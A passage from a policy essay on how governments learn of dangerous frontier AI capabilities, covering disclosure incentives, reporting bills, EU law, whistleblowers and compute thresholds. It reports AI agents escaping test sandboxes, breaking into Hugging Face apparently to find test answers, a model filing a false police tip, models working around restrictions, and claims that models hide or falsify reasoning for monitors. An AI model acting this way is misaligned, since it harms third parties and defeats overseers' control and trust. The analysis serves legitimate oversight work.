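E is the average over everything the test might find. The second value is always higher in the model. Companies that test and find bad news can hide it, because customers can't tell them from companies that never tested.

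Polinsky and Shavell found that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure could be better overall, depending on whether the extra good news that reaches customers under voluntary disclosure is worth more than the bad news that doesn't. They also found that the choice makes no difference under strict liability, because customers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk. That result is of little use for a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

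The case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for frontier AI than for ordinary products. In the model, letting companies withhold bad results is useful because more customers hear good ones. A government worried about biological weapons mostly wants the bad results, and the people at risk may never have been customers. The effect on testing is still a concern, and Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. This deterrent is probably strongest for tests with no commercial use. Customers will pay for a model that finds software flaws, so a developer has its own reasons to test that ability, but few customers will pay for help with a pathogen.

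Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would do no damage if the government also required testing and could regulate it perfectly. In practice it can't. They note that bicycle makers in America must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and that mattress makers must test for resistance to fire but not for poisonous smoke. A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps, and developers would know what they were.

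President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report the results of safety tests, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that it never required them to run specific tests or report particular capabilities. She proposes rules for a government-run project, but some of them would also suit private developers. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. Because the regular reports would be due even if nobody had found anything, a developer that had not tested for biological risks would have to say so or lie.

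She also recommends setting the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for a pause. This gives officials time to think and lets developers file a report without admitting that the model is too dangerous to run.

### What a reporting system would need

Developers sometimes have reasons other than greed for staying silent about a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from government, companies and research groups, and found that companies feared less secure organisations would leak their trade secrets. Developers could also get into legal trouble for what they found. If a model worked out classified nuclear information, the person prompting it might face prosecution for receiving secrets. In some cases, checking whether a model has an illegal capability could itself be a crime.

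Their solution has three roles. Finders, who may be the developer, a contractor or an independent researcher, report a capability. A coordinator inside government sorts the reports. Defenders, such as a health agency or a cybersecurity agency, act on them. The researchers wanted Congress to require developers of the most capable models to report and to protect those who do. They estimated that the coordinator would need about $8 million a year, which is very cheap for a government programme, and 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They assumed that most reports would come from five to ten companies. The estimate covers sorting the reports but not fixing the problems they reveal, which is a much larger job.

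Vague definitions could undermine this calculation. Many of the interviewees independently complained that nobody had defined dangerous capabilities precisely enough. If the law punishes companies for not reporting, a cautious company will report everything, and the government may overlook the one report that matters among the trivial ones. A less cautious company could use the same vagueness to justify reporting nothing.

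Kolt and colleagues focused more on who should receive which information. In their scheme, only governments would receive details of how a developer built a model and what it planned to train next. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, though developers would have to share their own to get it. The scheme also included safe harbours, rules that stop a report from increasing the legal liability of the company that files it. Kolt and colleagues suggested legal sanctions for dishonest or careless reports, and approved auditors to help detect such reports.

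The safe harbour matters most for the problem of developers avoiding tests. In the invented example, the company avoided a $20 million test because a bad result would cost it so much. Lowering that cost would give it less reason to stay ignorant. Ball and Kokotajlo's option of reporting through a government institute that keeps the developer's name from the public would help in the same way. But their proposal would let the developer's own safety plan determine what counts as a major capability, so a developer could avoid reporting by setting a high threshold.

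### The House bill of June 2026

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 25 June 2026 that would turn many of these ideas into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is broader than its title, because a developer would have to report some capabilities before any accident. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers were risky enough to cover. A covered developer would then have seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one of the following has occurred:

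- a model behaves as if it is trying to escape human control, for example by deceiving its evaluators or resisting shutdown;
- someone steals the model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model tries to copy them out by itself;
- a model has capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- a model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, and the developer has reason to think that this could have serious implications for security;
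- one of these things nearly caused serious harm, and only luck or some other outside circumstance prevented it.

Commerce could add to the list. It would also have to require faster reports when serious harm was imminent and inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving one.

The bill excludes attempts to escape control that appear only because a test was designed to provoke them, unless they indicate how the model would behave in real use. It has no such exclusion for weapons, so a developer would have to report a test result showing that a model could give a novice serious help with a pathogen.

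Under the bill, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate or punish that company. Officials could still use it to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty itself. Developers that stay silent would face subpoenas and fines of up to $2 million, with each further day counting as a separate offence. In the deterrence example, that fine lowered the necessary chance of detection to 22%, assuming that Commerce imposed the maximum and collected it.

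The bill works much like a rule that lets the state act only when a developer hides a dangerous capability, and it has the same gap because it doesn't require testing. A developer that hasn't looked for a capability neither knows nor reasonably believes that it exists. The protections reduce the temptation to avoid testing, but some remains because a report could still lead to a government response that delays a product.

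Merken and Scarcella report that Moran called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill." LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and has no amendments on file. *AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the legislation tracker PRIA, lists no recorded votes and shows that two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, joined as cosponsors in August. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027. A lighter bill, summarised in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would instead set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI flaws.

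### Dangers that nobody hid

Suppose every developer reported every dangerous capability within a week. One Monday, a developer tells the Commerce Department that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and that it will put the model's weights online on Friday. The developer has hidden nothing, so if concealment is the only ground for action, officials can prepare hospitals and warn laboratories, but they can't delay the release.

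The narrow rule has to work even for the unusual developer that would do this. A defender of the rule could answer that no sane company would, because its lawyers would object, customers might leave, and the publicity would be terrible. That is probably true of most developers most of the time, but a company with little money and great confidence in its own judgement has less to lose. In a less stark case, a developer might honestly believe that its safeguards are good enough while every outside expert thinks they aren't.

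How much this matters depends on whether outsiders can defend themselves. The power grid scenario ends well because agencies can repair software once they know about the flaws. Vaccines and other defences against a new pathogen take longer. If the danger is that the model escapes control, O'Brien and colleagues note that the developer may be the most relevant party in the first response, because it can quickly contain the model or take it out of service. In that case, information is not much use to the state unless it also has some power over the company.

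The rule also fails to cover dangers that the developer discovers too late. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A state that could punish only concealment would have had no grounds to intervene before or after the break-in, unless OpenAI had known beforehand that its agents could do this and said nothing. Earlier testing might have revealed the danger, but the rule would not have required it.

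When a developer has clearly hidden a capability, officials can't rely on its word. That justifies a fine, and a period in which outsiders test the company's models and read its records. Concealment alone doesn't justify shutting the model down, because the hidden capability may be modest and the model well guarded, while a rival's openly reported model is much more dangerous. An order to stop using a model needs evidence about the danger itself, and that evidence is just as relevant when the developer has been honest.

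## What do developers know about unreleased models that governments do not?

The first signs that a model is dangerous usually appear inside the company that trained it, in test results, security alerts and logs of what the model did. In 2026 companies passed on some of this information within a day and some only after months, and in several cases they hadn't noticed the signs.

### Mythos Preview

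Officials were comparatively well informed about Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking ability. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) traces the first public news of it to a leak that Fortune reported at the end of March. Anthropic described the model on 7 April and said about a week later that it would not release it to the general public. According to Anthropic, the model had found security flaws in all operating systems and browsers. When testers asked it to try to escape from a sealed test environment, it escaped and then emailed one of its developers to tell him.

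Anthropic first gave the model to about 20 trusted organisations and later to about 150, many of them responsible for critical infrastructure, so they could fix their software. It said it also worked with the federal government. It also offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández, who reported on the staffing of the European Commission's AI Office.

No American law required Anthropic to brief officials, but the briefings seem to have been useful. By 2 June the White House had set up its voluntary early-access scheme, and ten days later the Commerce Department issued an export order on the model's successors.

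But Anthropic had run the tests, judged what the results meant and chosen which organisations could start repairs first. A less careful company could have told officials nothing. Forrest doesn't say when Anthropic first spoke to officials, so it is unclear how long before the public they knew.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI understood its own models less well in July. During a test of hacking ability, its agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The technical report that OpenAI later published makes it possible to follow what the company could have known, and when:

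- 26 May: By this date agents had reached the internet through a flaw in a server that was supposed to supply them only with software. Around the same time, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other on the server, and some forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
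- 5 July: After the server failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down and blocked the known flaws. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents that had found another way out compromised parts of Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, which was a customer, asked whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
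- 20 July: After a new alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, realised that its own agents were probably the intruders, and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI went public quickly, one day after making the connection, but it was slow to make the connection. On 5 July, according to the report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't appreciate the significance of the messages between agents, although another team had seen some of them in May.

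It is therefore hard to say when OpenAI "knew" enough to report. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the House bill with a seven-day deadline, the due date would have depended heavily on which event counted as the start.

| Event that starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|
| Internal team sees forbidden internet access (about 26 May) | about 2 June |
| Staff trace an alert to a hacking test (27 June) | 4 July |
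| Staff find that agents control the server (5 July) | 12 July |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face (20 July) | 27 July |

Only the first two dates fall before the break-in began. A report on 4 July would have described something that the staff on call considered tolerable, and officials might well have agreed. OpenAI could also have invoked the bill's exemption for escape attempts that a test was designed to provoke. This test was designed to provoke hacking, which is similar enough to escape that lawyers could argue over whether the exemption applied.

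The bill was not law in any case. California's SB 53 was, but its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only when someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in met that description. In its public statement, OpenAI (2026) mentions contact with Hugging Face, with the maker of the server software and with several outside advisers. It doesn't mention notifying any authority, though it may have done so.

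Other companies then found incidents of their own. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that several models had gained unauthorised access to real systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A larger search brought the total to four incidents (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

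Anthropic already had the evidence in its logs before it carried out the review. A law that requires companies to report what they know does little to uncover evidence in logs nobody has read, unless it also requires them to monitor their tests.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

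Anthropic published the case two days after that, along with others in which Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Again, no general law required these disclosures, and a single false tip almost certainly wouldn't matter enough to investors to trigger the securities rule on cybersecurity incidents.

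The police had the tip in their records, marked as spam, but could not have known that an AI company's experiment had produced it. The experiment used Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had released the year before. Only Anthropic knew how it was using the model, and even thorough government testing of Haiku 4.5 would not have revealed this.

Officials might see a pattern in regular summaries of minor incidents that they would miss in individual reports. For example, the same habit of working around obstacles appeared in both the spam message and the Hugging Face break-in, but few officials would want a separate report on every spam message, since one alone is not a catastrophic risk.

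### Models that may never be released

The evidence about the newest models is weaker. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources for the claim that both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell. Many employees reportedly no longer believe these models can be safely released. Some sources said the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. There was also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

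Readers can't check most of this. People who talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the article gives no test results. But some of it fits the public record, because unreleased models produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and drove the attack on Hugging Face. The companies also didn't deny the main claim when they replied. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

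If the account is broadly right, the most capable models might never be used outside two or three companies. Officials would then have even less chance to learn about them from ordinary use.

### What outsiders can find out

Governments do know something, because the companies disclose some information that reflects badly on them. Most of the detail above comes from the companies. OpenAI's technical report describes its own staff's mistakes almost day by day. In September Anthropic published a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even after researchers had edited the record to make it clearer that the target was real.

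Government scientists can also measure capability if a developer gives them access. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest simulated company network. The two OpenAI models broke into the network without help in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result isn't a forecast of what would happen to a real company. The institute still judged that its independent measurement supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' hacking ability. The European Commission doesn't expect to have its own evaluation capacity until 2027.

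This reassurance is limited because companies can publish only the incidents they find, and they choose which of those to publish. Outsiders cannot tell how many are missing. The Hugging Face case is also weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if it alone had known about the break-in, because the victim announced it five days before OpenAI did.

The other limit is that a test measures a model only under particular conditions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argued at a briefing in September that companies often run models internally without the usual safeguards, and that published evaluations may not represent how they use them (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The summer's incidents support this, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that protections present in their public products were off during the tests that went wrong. Developers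 have good reason to turn safeguards off for these tests, because safeguards would hide how well a model can hack, but doing so makes testing one of the riskier things they do.

### Release, internal use and testing

Many safety laws begin to apply when a product reaches the market, which can be late for frontier AI. Pistillo (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. If every duty had begun at release, OpenAI would have owed none during those months, and none at any time for the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

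Internal use can also be riskier than public use in some ways. Employees may give a model access to the company's code and computing systems, and the company may use it to design and train the next model. A mistake at this stage could affect every later model, including those released to customers. Pistillo describes the worry that using models to build their successors could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results.

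California's SB 53 already applies to a developer once it starts training a frontier model, before the model is released. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and, by default, to send the state's emergency services office a summary of those assessments every three months.

Imposing duties earlier in development has drawbacks. Researchers produce many experimental versions of a model and discard most of them. Writing a full report on each would take a lot of work, and officials would learn little from it. An early version may also look more or less dangerous than the finished one. These objections are persuasive against requiring a safety report for every experiment, but much weaker against requiring a company to report that an experimental model has broken into someone else's computers.

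Legal duties that begin at internal use would still start too late to cover incidents during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and a company could say that it had not yet put the main model to use. A sensible law could require routine summaries once employees start doing real work with a model, but require incident reports from the start of training.

### Europe's research exemption

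The EU is now finding out how much it matters when a law starts to apply. Its AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, or that place AI systems on the market or put them into service there. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, and Article 2(6) excludes models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. According to its preamble, the Act should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research.

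Pistillo thinks there is a good case that a company puts a system into service when it lets its own staff use it, because the Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union." On this reading, the Act covers internal use unless the only purpose is scientific research, but it doesn't cover testing before the first internal use. A summary from Apollo Research adds that the Act might reach a system running abroad if, for example, staff in a European office use its output. Pistillo presents the whole question as open. One difficulty is that the definition refers to AI *systems*, while the duty to reduce large-scale risks falls on providers of the most capable *models*.

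Even if Pistillo is right, the Hugging Face incident looks like testing, so the Commission's best argument may concern GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the secret research model. Sol was no longer a pre-release model by July. If it was on sale in Europe, a later test of it was not a test "prior to" its arrival on the market. The duty to assess and reduce risks, as Pistillo reads it together with the EU's code of practice, also applies throughout a covered model's life. But this argument would not cover the research model, which was more capable and did most of the damage.

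Article 2(8) also says that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate attempt to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. Anthropic's experiment on live web pages fits it better, although the best-known case happened in Philadelphia, outside the EU.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the office judged these insufficient and demanded more. Lawyers objected that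 the research exemption put testing outside the office's authority.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to the latest account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), dated 6 December, proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission wins on that point, companies could be fined up to 3% of annual sales for how they run their laboratories. If it loses, the Act will apply fully to models on sale in Europe, but perhaps hardly at all to stronger models that are not on sale there.

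### When an employee is the only source

Officials may learn of a hidden danger from the company, a victim, or a journalist who gets a leak. Otherwise they probably depend on an employee. An employee who has seen an alarming log can report it long before an inspection would find it, but may lose their job for doing so.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer who came across the agents' messages by chance might not qualify. It applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate,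 but not to reports made to journalists or outside research groups.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by covering all employees and contractors. It would protect warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public safety even if the company had broken no law. Someone dismissed for such a warning could complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement and double back pay.

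On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The three dispute the company's account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

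The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company with dangerous models has good reason to set strict rules for sensitive information, since a careless leak could help a thief. It could also use those rules to dismiss people who tell outsiders more than it would like. SB 53 might not protect the three even if their account is correct, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management. Developers increasingly rely on groups like METR to check their work, and an employee who speaks frankly to such a group may have less legal protection than one who goes straight to the attorney general.

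## Can training compute pick out the models that need oversight?

Most duties in American frontier AI law depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California's whistleblower protections also depend on this threshold, because they cover only people who work for frontier developers. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Above that, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for harm on a very large scale. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

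Operations are still easy to count, but they have become a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

### Why lawmakers count operations

A large training run needs thousands of chips, which the developer has to reserve well in advance, so it can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and users can't be counted until people are using a product. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) called compute the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look, partly because it is available this early. They added that counting operations costs little, and that a company renting out the chips could confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets.

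Some scientific evidence also supports using compute as a sign of capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Models that predict text better can usually do more, although new abilities sometimes appear suddenly and unexpectedly.

A compute threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. About 10,000 of these chips would need a year to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because chips run well below their rated speed. A university department would not use that much compute by accident. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues describe the exclusion of academics,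 small companies and individual researchers as a major advantage.

### Doing the sum

For an ordinary language model, engineers use a simple estimate:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and for those only the active weights go into the sum.)

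Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. This takes 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. The developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold if the law counts later training.

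The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act counts it, along with fine-tuning and other substantial changes. California's law does the same. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes the compute developers use to generate artificial training data.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. They noted that scaling laws describe only that stage. Later training usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring its compute again each time would be impractical.

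The point about size is weaker now. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a stronger focus on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, but a compute count that excluded later training would now omit a stage that leading developers rely on heavily.

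Adding the operations used after pre-training to the total doesn't fully solve the problem either. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made at this stage can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a developer can get that much benefit from 1% more operations, the total will barely reflect it.

California's definition has another gap when two companies share the work. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on a model to cross the threshold. If one company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a model and publishes the weights, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model is over the threshold. But on a natural reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used enough computing power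 itself. SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, had a separate test for some such cases. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the final version also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, which would still have excluded the second company in this example.

### How better methods erode the line

Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, for example with better data or a more efficient design. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take this many after *t* years:

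10^26 / 6^t

The training compute needed for the same capability would fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It would fall below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. With the range of 3 to 60 times a year that Barnett cites in the case for acting early on a ban, the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 could take anywhere from seven months to two years. Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. OpenAI recently published the "pretraining loss" of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Bigger training runs also lower loss, so this isn't a direct measure of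 efficiency.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of better methods, because many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Davidson gives an example, with invented numbers, of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory with a few dozen chips might therefore fall further behind. But a mid-sized company could use most of these improvements and stay well below the American threshold, since 10^25 is a tenth of it.

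For some time none of this looked urgent, because the leading developers were increasing their training compute about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. On that trend, the newest models would stay above a fixed compute threshold, and only older capabilities would fall below it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, warned of the opposite problem, that advances in computing and continued investment could bring more and more developers within the law.

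### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

A leading developer can advance the frontier while staying under the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that, according to a post of 4 December by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's remark that in many cases the models "used considerably less". It also mentions a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so a narrow definition of training doesn't explain why the models fall under the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth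 in capability to better algorithms.

Take an imaginary Claude model that used 8 × 10^25 operations and is among the best in the world at hacking. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act it would not be a frontier model, and this would have several consequences:

- Anthropic's safety framework would not have to apply to it.
- If someone stole its weights, Anthropic would have no critical safety incident to report, because every kind of incident in the bill involves a frontier model.
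- The Secretary of Commerce could not suspend it. An emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model.

The last of these is the most serious, because the bill's crude coverage test would limit which models the government can stop, however strong the evidence against them.

Anthropic would probably still be a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. Replying to backslashN, another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the statement covers only "most" models, so Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's company-wide duties, such as protecting whistleblowers in California, would then continue. It might also choose to keep reporting on its smaller models, though the law would let it stop. The hypothetical model would be well above the European threshold.

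Kaplan's statement concerns one company, and OpenAI and Google may train with more compute. But one leading developer is enough to show that frontier models can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The episode also weakens the claim that outsiders can check training compute. Kaplan notes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and after the announcement was considering a figure about a quarter as large. An auditor with the developer's or its cloud provider's records could determine the figure, but someone working from a model's price and behaviour evidently can't estimate it to within the factor of three or four that decides whether the law applies.

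### Distillation and compute at run time

A developer can also make a capable model with relatively little compute by copying some of the ability of a model that took much more. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces many answers and a smaller "student" model trains on them. This is often more efficient than training on raw text because the teacher has already worked through the material.

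Suppose the student has 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by a teacher with a trillion parameters. By the standard formula, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the student's training takes 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the American line. Running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, so generating the data took about 2 × 10^25. Under the approach in the EU's preamble, officials would add the two figures and get 2.3 × 10^25, which is over the European line. The FRONTIER Act covers the original training run and later changes to the model but doesn't mention generating data, so the American total might well stay at 3 × 10^24. Neither total clearly includes the compute used to train the teacher.

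This is less of a loophole when one company trains both models, because training the teacher probably already made it a frontier developer, and the student is usually weaker than the teacher. The harder case is a company that trains a student on answers from someone else's public model, since it could end up with a very capable system without ever doing a large training run.

The legal total also leaves out the compute that a model uses after training. A model often does better if it can reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in only 1% of its attempts, but can tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

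1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

When a user runs a model repeatedly on the same task, its weights and training compute stay the same. Whether such a model is dangerous depends largely on how much the user is willing to spend on those attempts.

Lawmakers can't sensibly add run-time compute to the threshold, because a developer doesn't know before release how much its customers will use. They can account for it more easily in testing, by requiring evaluators to give the model plenty of compute. But a law would require such tests only for models it already covers.

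### Compute as a first filter

Serious defenders of compute thresholds propose them as a way to decide which models to examine, not as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute as an initial filter. Developers of models above the threshold would have to notify the government and run tests, and the results would determine which safeguards they needed. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call a threshold a trigger for further scrutiny, and say there must be a way to update it. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), written by an expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, considered compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes.

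This is a good answer to the complaint that the compute threshold catches harmless models, but a much worse one to the complaint that it misses dangerous ones. A cheap medical screening test can still work well if it raises false alarms, because a second test clears the healthy patients, but not if it misses many of the sick, who are never sent for the second test. Kaplan's statement is evidence of this kind of miss.

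Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and proposed adding other measures as it did. They suggested combining compute with tests of capability, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. (Company revenue is another candidate, and the EU can already designate a model below its line because of what the model can do.)

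A simpler fix would keep the compute threshold but use it only to identify companies. Once a developer had trained one model above 10^26 operations, its duties would extend to all its models of similar capability, however little compute each one took. This would cover Anthropic's smaller models at almost no extra cost, since the company must already have staff who do this work. It would not cover a company whose models are all below the threshold.

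Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike compute, loss improves when methods improve. But it doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, and models learn much of their skill at science and coding that way. OpenAI also measured loss on a sample of its own code, so other companies' figures would not be directly comparable. And before training, a developer can choose how many operations to use but can only predict the loss.

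### Moving the line

If the right compute threshold changes every year, a law needs a way to update it. The main laws and bills assign that task to different people.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute line | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or national governments object | Either |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, by yearly regulation | Either |
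| SB 53 | The Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Either |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An official in the Commerce Department | Up only |

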